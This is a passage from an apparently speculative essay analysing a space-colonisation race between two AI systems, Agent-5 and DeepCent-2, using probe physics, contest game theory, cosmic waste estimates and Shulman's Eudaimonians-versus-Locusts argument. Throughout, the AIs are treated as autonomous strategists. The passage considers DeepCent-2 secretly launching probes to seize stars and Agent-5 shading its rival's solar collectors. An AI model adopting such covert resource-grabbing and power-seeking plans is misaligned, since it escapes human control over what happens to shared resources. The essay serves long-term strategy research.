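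The lottery rule applies only when most probes are lost. On a safe route, both systems' probes would survive, and the first to launch would arrive first. If DeepCent-2 launched at top speed a day before Agent-5, it would stay a day ahead to the edge of the reachable universe. So a shared speed limit makes extra resources less useful and an early launch more useful.

### Waiting and launching early

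While engines are still improving, an early launch can be a mistake. A probe that waits d years and then flies at v₂ will overtake one that leaves now at v₁ if

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d,

where L is the distance. Over a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a gain of one billionth of the speed of light shortens the trip by a year, so it is worth a year's delay. Over short distances, the gain has to be much larger. A probe bound for Alpha Centauri at 0.8c would have to speed up to about 0.98c to make up for a year's wait.

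*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) calculates when a single civilisation should stop waiting for faster ships and launch. If top speed doubles every h years, launching later no longer means arriving sooner once the trip takes less than h/ln 2 years. The speed record rose from about one metre per second for an 1804 steam locomotive to 17 kilometres per second for Voyager 1, doubling about every 15 years. At that rate, the civilisation should launch once the trip takes less than about 22 years. Superhuman AI systems might improve their engines much faster, and would then arrive sooner by waiting until their probes were close to the maximum possible speed.

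In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is in no hurry to colonise space, because waiting a few years would put very little of the universe beyond its reach. But if DeepCent-2 could already launch at top speed, Agent-5's delay might let its rival reach every target first.

Sandberg expects that two rational groups might both wait until their technology stops improving, after which the richer one wins everywhere. The richer group would have a reason to launch early only if its extra resources added more speed than future engines would. The poorer group loses if it waits, so it may try to launch early in secret.

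A secret launch would gain mostly nearby stars. Suppose DeepCent-2 launches at 0.8c and Agent-5 follows ten years later at 0.9c. DeepCent-2 reaches every star within 72 light-years first, or about 6,000 stars, and Agent-5 overtakes it everywhere else. If Agent-5 noticed and launched after one year instead of ten, DeepCent-2 would be first only to the few stars within about seven light-years. Even 6,000 stars are a negligible part of the reachable universe, so they would matter little unless DeepCent-2 could use them to speed up its next launch.

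### Nearby stars first, distant ones later

A comment on *To reduce astronomical waste* suggests settling nearby systems with slow probes and using their resources to develop faster ones. Sandberg works out a version in which the new resources provide launch energy. His example is a race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group has 80% of a solar system's resources and launches immediately at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The other could reach only 0.55c at first, so going directly would take it 361 years.

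The poorer group settles nearby stars instead, in a region with resources worth 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. Its territory is a growing sphere, so its resources increase with the cube of time. On Sandberg's formula, after about 12 years it controls roughly five solar systems' worth and can launch at about 0.99c. It arrives 214 years after the start of the race, 26 years ahead of its rival, which began with four times its resources. The plan fails if the group gathers resources for less than seven years, because it is still too slow, or for more than forty, because its rival is too far ahead.

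The calculation assumes that the group can use a star's resources as soon as it arrives. Sandberg says that a long delay could defeat the strategy, and mentions an earlier estimate of about 40 years. With that delay, the poorer group in his example would arrive after about 254 years and lose, and the strategy would work only at distances of about 280 light-years or more. He also leaves out the work of combining the energy of several stars for one launch.

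Sandberg says the richer group makes a major strategic mistake in this example, because it could have taken the same nearby stars with faster probes and then launched for the distant target. The example therefore shows why Agent-5 should not ignore nearby stars, and why DeepCent-2 would benefit from taking some before Agent-5 noticed, but it does not show that a poorer system can generally catch up.

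Harvesting more nearby territory makes a group's probes faster only up to a limit. The radius the group must harvest grows only with the cube root of the launch energy, and more energy is of little use once the probes reach top speed. This is partly why Sandberg expects a race to use up only a very small part of the reachable resources.

### How a head start becomes speed

A short head start could give one AI system more resources than its rival. If both robot economies double every D years and Agent-5 starts h years earlier from the same size, it has 2^(h/D) times its rival's resources for as long as both keep growing. A six-month lead gives it 41% more resources if the economies double every year, but 64 times as much if they double every month. If Agent-5 starts with a smaller economy, its advantage shrinks in proportion.

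The speed a rival can gain from those resources depends on the engine. Sandberg's probes get their initial push from a launcher at home and carry fuel only for braking. Project Daedalus, a British starship study from the 1970s, is a much less favourable model. Its ship would weigh 54,000 tonnes, carry all its own fuel and take a payload of around 500 tonnes to 0.12c, with no means of stopping. A version that reserved half its total speed change for braking would reach 0.06c.

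A rocket that carries all its fuel gains speed only with the logarithm of its mass. Scaling up the braking version of Daedalus gives

v = 0.0128c × ln(M/500 tonnes),

where M is the launch mass. A ship of 5 million tonnes would reach 0.12c, and one of 50 billion tonnes only 0.24c. The formula ignores the weight of tanks and engines, so it is too generous to very large ships. In Sandberg's model, by contrast, γ grows in direct proportion to the resources per probe.

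With the poorer rocket, a six-month head start with annual doubling can still produce a clear lead. If DeepCent-2 sends a 5-million-tonne ship to Alpha Centauri and Agent-5 sends one 41% heavier at the same time, Agent-5's ship arrives about 16 months earlier on a voyage of 35 years. With Sandberg's launcher and a rival flying at γ = 2, the same advantage gives a lead of only about four months at that star, because both trips take less than five years. Better engines would therefore narrow the lead in a race for the nearest stars. Luck could decide such a race, since a probe might need months after landing to find usable ore.

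Rapid growth also affects when to launch. For a Daedalus-type ship bound for Alpha Centauri and an economy that doubles every year, the best plan is to keep building until the ship weighs about 2 billion tonnes and can fly at 0.2c. If the economy doubles every month, the formula gives a ship about twenty times as heavy as Jupiter. The formula is no longer realistic at that point, but the system should clearly keep growing until it runs short of material or its rival is about to leave.

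A head start could also become permanent before any probe leaves. The Sun's energy is limited, and the system that builds collectors closest to the Sun can shade those farther out. If Agent-5 were far enough ahead, it might keep DeepCent-2 from launching any probes.

### One undisclosed star

If DeepCent-2 can launch, secretly sending a probe to one star might give it a lasting share of the galaxy. Suppose it chooses Wolf 359, a dim star about 7.9 light-years away, while Agent-5 takes the Sun's other neighbours, including Lalande 21185 at 8.3 light-years. The next star beyond Wolf 359 is Ross 128, about four light-years from Wolf 359 and between six and seven from Lalande 21185. If both systems had to build new probes at their first stop, and both flew at 0.8c, DeepCent-2 would reach Ross 128 about four years before Agent-5's probe from Lalande 21185. It could repeat this farther out and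 claim a widening wedge of the galaxy.

Agent-5 could instead send a probe straight from the Sun to Ross 128, which would take 14 years. DeepCent-2 would need 10 years just to reach Wolf 359, and probably decades more to build an industry there. That base would help DeepCent-2 only if its targets were too distant for a single flight from the Sun, or if Wolf 359's resources made its later probes much faster than those Agent-5 had already launched.

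How much a secret star is worth therefore depends largely on how far a probe can fly without stopping. If probes can cross between galaxies in one flight, and Agent-5 launches them everywhere at top speed, DeepCent-2 gets Wolf 359 and little else. If they can fly only about ten light-years at a time, there are around ten possible first stops, and an AI that holds one of them might get roughly a tenth of the galaxy. With a range of 100 light-years, DeepCent-2's base might be one of 10,000 possible stops at a similar distance from the Sun, but even a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way is about 25 million stars.

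### When a small lead takes everything

The table shows how a six-month head start could affect DeepCent-2 in a single round of launches from the Sun, assuming both economies start at the same size, both systems launch on the same day, and the first to arrive keeps the site.

| Economies double every | Agent-5's resources compared with DeepCent-2's | DeepCent-2's share if plans are public | Share if plans are secret | Share in a lottery at top speed |
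|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | None | 35% | 41% |
| Three months | 4 times | None | 12.5% | 20% |
| Month | 64 times | None | 0.8% | 1.5% |

If plans are public, the rival with even slightly more resources wins everything, as long as extra resources still increase speed. If plans are secret or the rivals share a speed limit, they split the targets, but very unevenly if their economies grow fast enough. After six months of monthly doubling, DeepCent-2 gets about 1% of the targets in either case.

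Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would probably both reach top speed if they had time to build much of a solar swarm. Even with 1.5% of a finished swarm, DeepCent-2 could carry out Armstrong and Sandberg's whole 0.99c launch in about six days if it could make enough antimatter. Agent-5 would need a little over two hours. If most probes survived the flight, their probes would reach the same worlds within about a week of each other, even after a journey of billions of years. Agent-5 would then take everything only if a few days' lead were enough to keep a rival out.

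## How much of the resources a race would consume

Hanson's papers on burning the cosmic commons never estimate what fraction of the resources a race would use up. His model is consistent with losing half the reachable universe or a millionth of it. In a 2026 LessWrong thread, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai, who had discussed the model with Hanson in 1998, offered a simple way to estimate the waste. Dai was arguing against strategy-stealing, the claim that an agent can keep its share of influence by copying its rivals. The claim assumes that the total to be shared is fixed, but Dai thought a race would shrink it.

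### A contest for a second galaxy

In Dai's game, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its own half on the contest and wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If player A spends a and player B spends b, A ends up with

U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

galaxies. A small extra amount of spending costs A that amount and wins it b/(a + b)² times as much of the second galaxy. A should keep spending until b/(a + b)² falls to 1. B faces the same problem, so they spend equally, and setting a = b gives 1/(4a) = 1, or a = 0.25.

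Each player therefore uses up half of what it owned and gets half of the second galaxy. It ends up with 0.75 galaxies, compared with 1 if neither had spent anything, so together the players lose a quarter of the two galaxies. Neither can do better by stopping alone, because a player that spent nothing while its rival spent 0.25 would win none of the second galaxy and end up with only the half galaxy it started with.

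Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying for government favours. It uses the same lottery rule that would apply to Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 if their probes flew at top speed and most were lost on the way.

### More players and larger prizes

The game extends easily to n equal players, though the calculations here are not Dai's. If the prize is worth V, each player spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. Two players together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it.

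These formulas assume that the players have enough resources to burn the predicted amount. Two players who together own one galaxy would burn all of it to compete for two more, so they would have nothing left to burn for a larger prize. The table shows what two players would lose in several cases.

| Held at the start | Prize | Amount burned | Share of everything lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 galaxy | 1 galaxy | 0.5 galaxies | 25% |
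| 1 galaxy | 2 galaxies | 1 galaxy | 33% |
| 1 galaxy | 99 galaxies | 1 galaxy | 1% |
| 1 galaxy | 20 billion galaxies | 1 galaxy | One part in 20 billion |
| 1 galaxy | 999 galaxies, won one after another | About 500 galaxies | About 50% |

In the last row, the players can use each galaxy only to compete for the next one, so they repeat Dai's game 999 times and burn half of every galaxy except the last.

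Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would start with one solar system between them and compete for about 10²² stars. If they could target all of those stars from the solar system, they might use up the entire solar system and still lose a negligible share of the total resources, though this would be disastrous for anyone living there. They would lose roughly half of the total only if they had to keep competing from each place they had just claimed, for resources not much greater than those the place itself contained.

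The result also depends on how much a player gains by spending more. Suppose each player's share depended on its spending raised to the power 0.1, so that doubling its spending barely helped. Two players would then together consume 5% of the prize's value instead of 50%. If the bigger spender always took everything, they would on average consume the prize's full value.

### What extra speed buys

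Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that using extra resources would probably gain very little. He tentatively thought that a very small fraction of the available resources could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed, so using more would not win a larger share. He added that he had not looked into the question seriously.

Dai answered with a summary written by a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the summary, kinetic energy grows without limit near the speed of light, so rivals trying to outpace each other would have to turn almost all local resources into propulsion. Another commenter objected that the summary was not quantitative enough, and that after enough nines in 0.99...9c, one more could hardly give a meaningful advantage. Dai agreed that the summary was not conclusive.

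The time saved by going faster starts large but shrinks quickly. On a flight of a billion light-years, going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times the energy and saves about 9 million years. Going from 0.999c to 0.9999c multiplies the energy by a further 3.3 and saves 900,000 years, and going from there to 0.99999c saves 90,000. Even a lead of 90,000 years is decisive if the first probe to arrive keeps the site.

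Dust and heat would probably stop the escalation before the leads became too short to matter. Heavier shielding raises the dust limit, though, and Sandberg notes that a group could in principle use any amount of resources to build ever faster probes. By his formula, doubling the mass of a very fast probe roughly doubles the Lorentz factor γ it can safely reach. The launch then takes about four times the energy, and the probe falls only a quarter as far behind a beam of light. He expects heating and radiation to stop this escalation eventually.

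Even very fast launches would use only a tiny part of the reachable universe. If a group could turn matter into energy perfectly, the mass of one solar system would be enough to launch 54,000 tonnes of probes at γ = 3.7 towards each of 10²² stars. (Sandberg gives a figure ten times lower, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) At γ = 100, it would still be enough for 2,000 tonnes per star.

Sandberg also considers γ = 10⁸, far beyond what probes made of ordinary matter could probably survive. Launching the same probes at that speed would take about a hundred million times as much energy as at γ = 2. Even if the slower launch used up a whole solar system, the faster one would use up only a hundred million of them, or one star in every 10¹⁴ within reach. Sandberg concludes that a fast expansion would use very little compared with the resources it could reach.

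### More ships instead of faster ones

Dai had a better reply. If extra speed stopped being useful, rivals could still send more ships, including warships and escorts.

Sandberg accepts that large numbers of probes could use up any amount of resources. He thinks sending so many would be rational only on very dangerous routes or in a gamble between rivals at top speed, which is essentially Dai's game. His low estimate of the total waste therefore applies to a race decided by speed and does not cover one decided by the number of probes.

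Extra probes stop being useful once at least one is nearly certain to arrive. If half the probes survive, ten are enough for a 99.9% chance that at least one gets through. If only one in a million survives, the same chance requires about 7 million. If losses are about what Armstrong and Sandberg and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* allow for, several thousand probes per galaxy would almost guarantee an arrival, and millions more would not arrive any sooner.

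Warships and escorts could remain useful for much longer. If probes from Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 reached the same star within a few days of each other, the larger force might take it. Each AI would then have a reason to outnumber the other, with no obvious point at which to stop. But if a small early garrison could hold off a much larger fleet, an AI would gain little from sending one.

### How far the probes can fly

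Even large fleets launched from one solar system would consume only that system's resources. The waste would reach a cosmic scale only if settlers also consumed the territory they won. Dai suggested this might happen if probes could not compete beyond some distance, such as ten times the average gap between neighbouring galaxies. The owners of newly settled galaxies would then have unclaimed targets within range, and would be tempted to use up their galaxies on more ships.

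On Ord's figures, galaxies are about 10 million light-years apart on average, so Dai's suggested range would be about 100 million light-years. The first galaxy would have some 4,000 others within range, so it could lose all its resources without much effect on the total. But the new galaxies within range would soon become fewer relative to those launching the probes. At a billion light-years from home, the next 100 million light-years contain only about 20% more galaxies than the last 100 million. If both systems had colonies all along the frontier, each advance would resemble Dai's original game, and they could burn roughly half of the galaxies' resources as they went.

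If probes could reach any galaxy directly, both systems would launch probes at all of them from home, leaving no unclaimed galaxies to justify burning the ones they had won. A probe's range therefore affects the waste far more than its top speed does. A range of 100 million light-years might allow a loss of half the reachable universe, while an unlimited range would keep the loss close to zero.

### How fast settlers can burn a star

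Short flights would lead to heavy waste only if settlers could release a galaxy's energy quickly enough to use it in the race. Stars radiate energy much too slowly for this. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its whole life. If a colony captured all the light from a star like the Sun for thirty years and used it to launch probes, it would consume about three billionths of the star's lifetime output. Even if settlers did this at every star in the universe, they would waste almost nothing.

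Black holes can turn matter into energy more completely. Matter heats up and shines as it spirals in. According to *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, this releases 5% to 10% of the mass as energy if the black hole is not spinning, and in theory up to 42% if it is. The essay proposes dismantling stars and feeding them to artificial quasars, giant black holes that would each swallow tens to hundreds of solar masses a year.

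This would still be slow compared with a race. Light from the falling matter pushes back on the matter behind it, which normally limits how fast a black hole can feed. At 10% efficiency, a hole takes roughly 50 million years to swallow its own mass, and at 42% it takes about 200 million. A probe near light speed would cross Dai's suggested range in 100 million years. If DeepCent-2's colony used starlight to launch a few probes soon after landing, it could claim many of the targets before Agent-5's black holes had released most of their energy.

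Another commenter had similarly objected to Dai that by the time settlers in the middle of the territory were harvesting significant energy, the frontier would probably be far away.

Dai suggested that settlers might instead use very small black holes, which should spontaneously turn their mass into radiation, known as Hawking radiation. A black hole of a billion kilograms would disappear within a few thousand years. However, it would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton, so making trillions of such black holes or feeding matter into them could be extremely difficult, and nobody knows whether it is possible.

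Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing space settlements, also treats the speed of harvesting as the main uncertainty. It calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear", but warns that the worst case could consume much of the universe's potential value.

Greenblatt's position seems more likely, because Dai's scenario needs several uncertain conditions to all hold. Probes would have to be limited to fairly short flights, settlers would need a way to burn stars quickly, and larger fleets would have to keep winning more territory. If any of these conditions failed, the waste would probably be small. But there is no good estimate of how likely each one is, so a very wasteful race remains possible.

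The share of resources a race would consume also depends on which ones settlers could eventually use. In the inventory by Sandberg and colleagues, stars contain less than 1% of the mass that probes launched at 0.99c could reach. Gas accounts for about 14%, nearly all of it between galaxies, and dark matter for about 85%. A race that burned every star would be a disaster for settlers who could use only stars and planets, but settlers who could use everything would lose less than 1% of the total.

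### Black holes and pooled mass

Dai also argued that a given loss of mass might cause a more than proportional loss of value. The argument depends on negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy, or disorder, and the most it could have. Computers that erase information have to put the resulting entropy somewhere, so they use up negentropy even if they lose no energy.

For most uses of ordinary matter, the maximum entropy grows in proportion to mass, but a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. One black hole can therefore absorb twice as much entropy as two holes of half its mass. In a mailing-list exchange with Dai in the late 1990s, Hanson called black holes by far the largest source of negentropy and expected advanced civilisations to want to use them.

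The square rule raises the losses in Dai's game. If one galaxy's mass in a single black hole is worth 1, two galaxies pooled together are worth 4. If two players divide them peacefully and use them separately, the total value is only 2. If they first burn resources as in Dai's game, each is left with 0.75 galaxies worth 0.56, for a total of about 1.1. Dividing the galaxies would therefore lose half the value, and the contest would lose nearly half of the rest. This calculation assumes the same spending as in the original game, but players who valued mass this way might spend a different amount.

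The expansion of space limits how much mass anyone could pool. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation whose collectors travelled out at the speed of light could bring home 7.7% of the reachable mass. This would be about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, but would fall by a factor of about a hundred if the civilisation could not use gas and dark matter as fuel. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* proposes beaming energy home instead of moving matter, and gives a similar range of 1% to 8%. So a civilisation would gain from pooling mass within one region of the universe, and distant galaxies would still be worth using separately.

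*Negentropy Overrated?*, a LessWrong post, questions whether negentropy would be scarce. In principle, a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, does not have to create entropy. It can also simulate an ordinary computer with a fairly mild increase in time and memory. It would still make errors, and correcting them means erasing information, so negentropy would keep some value. But a system with very reliable computers might need little of it.

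### The cost of using energy early

A race could also waste resources by making settlers use them too soon. Sandberg thinks that early conflict, or incentives to use resources early, could reduce what those resources eventually achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. The figure comes from the 2017 paper by Sandberg and colleagues, which tries to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Its "aestivation hypothesis" is that advanced civilisations claim their territory and then lie dormant until the universe is much colder. (Animals that aestivate sleep through the hot season.)

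The argument has four steps:

- Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
- Refrigerating a computer also takes energy, so the cheapest way to keep it cold is to connect it to the coldest surroundings available. In the far future this will be the background radiation left over from the early universe, which is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K).
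- The expansion of space cools this radiation exponentially. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature reaches a permanent minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, because an accelerating universe produces a faint radiation of its own.
- The energy needed to erase each bit falls in proportion to the temperature, so a joule saved until then can erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today.

If this is right, the Earth's mass could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

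Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use the full multiplier in practice. At the lowest temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, and the cosmic background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. A joule could then erase roughly 270 million times as many bits as it can now.

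Even with the full multiplier, the loss from a race would depend on how much matter the AIs used early. If Agent-5 burned 1% of its matter on probes and saved the other 99%, it would lose about 1% of its eventual computation. The loss would approach 100% only if competition made Agent-5 use nearly all its matter early, perhaps because it expected DeepCent-2 to seize whatever it saved.

### Why waiting may not help

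Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis rests on a mistake about thermodynamics. They object that computers do not have to put their entropy into the background radiation, because today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and could absorb more. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised his argument fairly.

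For example, an ideal engine running between two objects at different temperatures can power a machine that erases bits and moves the resulting entropy into the colder object. The machine can run until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase equals the objects' initial negentropy, measured in bits, however warm or cold the sky is. The process is reversible and does not involve the background radiation, so the settlers gain nothing by waiting for the sky to cool.

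Hanson had made a similar point to Dai in January 1998, arguing that a computer with a heat engine could gain as much by erasing bits at a high temperature as at a low one. Dai agreed, though he guessed that moving information might be more convenient than moving energy.

Waiting can help later, once settlers control all the matter they can reach and have let it settle to a uniform temperature. The remaining source of negentropy is then the difference between the warm matter and the cooling sky. For matter with heat capacity C at temperature T_R and a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues calculate that an ideal engine could erase

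N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits. If the matter is at 300 K and the sky at 3 K, the expression in the last brackets is about 94. If the settlers wait until the sky is at 0.03 K, it is about 9,990, so they can erase over a hundred times as many bits. If they use the temperature difference immediately and then keep using it as the sky cools, they get almost nothing beyond the first 94.

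But settlers with spare matter could put off that choice. They could build an insulated container, trap some of the background radiation inside and use it as a cold sink for entropy. Since the radiation would stay under their control, they could later reverse the process. They could repeat this as long as they could find matter for more containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilisation another reason to control as much matter as possible, even if it is otherwise useless. The rebuttal therefore removes one of the disadvantages of racing for Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 and gives them another reason to race.

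Existing black holes might also make waiting unnecessary. Sandberg and colleagues mention that large ones are already far colder than the background radiation. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K and will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years. In principle, settlers could put entropy into it today using less energy than if they waited for the background to cool to 10⁻⁸ K, but it would absorb entropy extremely slowly if they used so little energy.

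The rebuttal seems convincing for settlers who use their resources carefully, but a race could make them careless. If they let waste heat escape into space while the sky is still warm, they lose some of what they could have gained by waiting, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating the seed corn. Settlers hurrying to build an industry before a rival landed might accept that loss.

Running computers quickly also uses more negentropy. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* explains that the negentropy needed for each operation is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. A colony that worked ten times faster because of a rival would therefore use about ten times as much for each operation. If the rush lasted a few decades, this would hardly reduce the colony's total supply. But Hanson also expects settlers to stay active enough to watch for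 and respond to attacks, which would use up resources for as long as they distrusted their neighbours.

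## Whether settlers with other goals can keep up with pure expanders

Even if a race wasted very little, one kind of system could end up with nearly everything. Suppose DeepCent-2 is a locust, which values only further expansion, while Agent-5 wants galaxies so it can use them for something else. Both start with the same resources and engines. Would Agent-5 end up with less than half of the galaxies they claim, just because its goal is different?

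The obvious way for Agent-5 to keep up is to behave exactly like the locust until there is nothing left to claim, and only then turn to its own purpose. This plan fails if the extra goal slows its probes, if the goal changes along the way, if Agent-5 can't wait that long, or if the locust gains ground by doing something Agent-5 would refuse to do. Winning the race wouldn't show that Agent-5's purpose is good, since a system could win and then do something terrible with the resources.

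### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this plan to Carl Shulman, who argued for it in 2012. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and create little happiness, or even cause misery. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could travel at nearly maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then divert resources to making people happy. AI runs the probes on both sides, so the argument applies to Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 with little change.

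Carrying an extra goal might add very little weight to a probe. Any probe needs astronomical records for navigation, a large library of technology and an AI that can build an industry, perhaps many exabytes of data in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to eventually create happy people might take up a billionth more storage. Since engines, tools and shielding probably weigh far more than the storage does, Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would affect their progress far more.

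The table shows how much room for error this guess leaves. It applies Sandberg's speed formula to two systems that send equal numbers of probes over 10 billion light-years at γ = 2, ignoring the expansion of space. One system's probes are slightly heavier. The last column assumes that chance typically shifts each probe's arrival by about a year either way, and that the first to arrive keeps the site.

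| Extra mass per probe | Delay | Share of sites won by the lighter probes |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 1.4 days | 50.1% |
| One part in 10 billion | 4.6 months | 61% |
| One part in a billion | 3.9 years | 99.7% |
| 1% | 39 million years | Nearly 100% |

So over such distances, a probe that was a billionth heavier would lose a close race, though an extra trillionth would do no harm. Shulman's conclusion still seems right, because Agent-5's goals might not add any mass. A locust needs stored goals too, and Agent-5 could write its own into memory that its probes carried anyway. And once dust and heat limited the speed of both systems' probes, a slightly heavier probe would be no slower.

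The expansion of space limits how far any civilisation can travel, so a tiny speed disadvantage would not matter within the reachable universe. In an endless universe without that limit, any speed disadvantage would eventually be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a civilisation slower by one part in a trillion would fall a trillion light-years behind. The Locusts, who only expand, would surround the Eudaimonians, who have other goals, and take almost everything, though the Eudaimonians might keep a sphere billions of light-years across.

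### What only a locust would burn

Shulman also had to account for waste. A Locust colony stranded behind the frontier has no use for its resources except to help expansion. It might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or take apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice that made them a trillionth faster for a while. The Eudaimonians would make similar sacrifices at first, wherever the extra speed gained more resources than it consumed. But as the universe filled up, less would be left to gain, and they would have no reason to use up the last sites for speed.

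Dai's game shows when this difference matters. Two players each own half a galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a prize worth V galaxies. A locust would burn its whole half. An opponent that wants to keep as much as possible should respond by burning √(V/2) − 1/2 galaxies, or nothing if that amount is negative, or its whole half if that amount is more than 1/2.

| Size of the prize | Amount the patient player burns | Patient player's share of the prize |
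|---|---|---|
| 0.5 galaxies or less | Nothing | None |
| 1 galaxy | 0.21 galaxies | 29% |
| 1.5 galaxies | 0.37 galaxies | 42% |
| 2 galaxies or more | 0.5 galaxies | 50% |

The patient player matches the locust when there is a lot to win and gives up when there is little. In a race for the reachable universe, the remaining prize starts out enormous and shrinks to nothing, so the locust would gain ground mainly over the last sites. This supports Shulman's argument.

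Matching a locust could still be very wasteful if probes had a short range, because Agent-5 might have to burn most of the galaxies it wanted. But the conditions that would keep waste low would also protect systems with other goals, because a locust would then have almost no use for its extra resources.

### Foresight and self-control

Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work. A group with a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of the resources that nobody had burned, but only if it competed as aggressively as everyone else and used its sites only once they were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson cautioned that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

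Another reader answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This seems a good reply for AI systems, because Agent-5 would not have to persuade each new generation of colonists to put off their reward for another million years.

A more sceptical commenter pointed out that the plan needs further assumptions. If a mutation removed the happiness goal from one of the Eudaimonians' own probes, its descendants might outcompete the rest. If settlers could not defend their sites efficiently, they might have to devote all their resources to weapons to survive. Someone would also have to build the goal into the probes despite gaining nothing personally from it.

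Shulman thought the last problem was manageable, because launching the first probes would require mobilising huge resources and few people would rally around a machine that only copied itself. On defence, he pointed to the great distances between stars. He conceded that having to defend a site could interfere with very slow plans, such as using a star's energy over trillions of years, but said settlers could at least use their resources quickly. The commenter became a little less pessimistic.

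Another reader asked whether "maximise welfare" was really so easy to write as an instruction. Shulman answered that choosing a goal is a separate problem from carrying it. Choosing one is a serious problem for humans who want their values to spread, but Agent-5 would already have goals of its own.

### Strategy-stealing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a more general form of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world where humans control 99% of resources and AI with goals they don't share controls 1%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divided the humans into 99 groups, each able to gain influence as effectively as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should have 99% of the total.

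The symmetry depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence that its holder can later use for whatever it wants. Shulman's Eudaimonians copy the Locusts in this sense by collecting galaxies in the same way.

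A system can keep its share of influence and still not get what it wants. In the discussion below the post, Dai gave the example of a situation where time is critical, and Christiano agreed that he had meant the assumption as one step in an argument. For a system racing a locust, the difference between keeping influence and achieving its goals could matter for three kinds of goal.

If Agent-5 wants to create happy lives soon, it can start at each site once that site's probes have left, even if the race continues elsewhere. The site is then no longer useful to the race. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the wait could be a few decades, which is a small loss over the life of a star. A system that wants to save its resources until the universe is much colder has a harder problem, because it would have to guard them for hundreds of billions of years against neighboring pure expanders with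 no reason to leave them alone.

A system that refuses to create suffering might be at a more lasting disadvantage. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, argues that such a system has to weigh expansion against the suffering it might cause. The system might spend time working out how to colonise space without causing suffering, or whether to colonise at all, while a rival that doesn't care can simply start. One commenter doubted that the disadvantage would be large, and compared such concern about suffering to religion, which takes up much of believers' time without obviously leaving them with fewer descendants.

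The size of this penalty depends on whether Agent-5 is delayed once or at every stop. If it could design a probe that worked equally well without suffering, it would lose only the time spent on the design. But Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, suspects that suffering is important for learning quickly. If he is right, and the colonies that learn fastest also expand fastest, Agent-5's colonies would expand more slowly in every generation.

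Heavy discounting of the future would be worse than either. If Agent-5 valued everything 1% less for each year of delay, a probe that returned a billion times the resources used to send it would be worth sending only if those resources came within about 2,100 years. Agent-5 would settle some nearby stars and leave the rest of the galaxy to DeepCent-2. It would value a galaxy that took a billion years to reach at a third or more of its full value only if it discounted by no more than about a billionth per year.

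Christiano argued in 2013 that competition selects for patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the distant future do more to shape it. Selfish goals might have spread in nature only because animals don't plan backwards from distant aims. An animal that wants food and offspring for their own sake will gather and multiply without such planning, but an AI can gather resources for any purpose. Christiano's 2019 post therefore treats impatience as a one-time handicap. Impatient people lose their long-run influence at the start, and the rest can still keep up. Dai objected that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, and Christiano said he was worried about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future.

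Tomasik doubts that patience gives altruists much of an advantage. Corporations and armed forces can also be strategic, and selfish people who expect to live for billions of years have as much reason as anyone to care about the distant future. He expects altruism to survive as a minority value, perhaps about as common as it is among today's elites. This guess makes more sense for a society with many competing groups than for a race between two AI systems, where the outcome depends on which goals those two systems happen to have.

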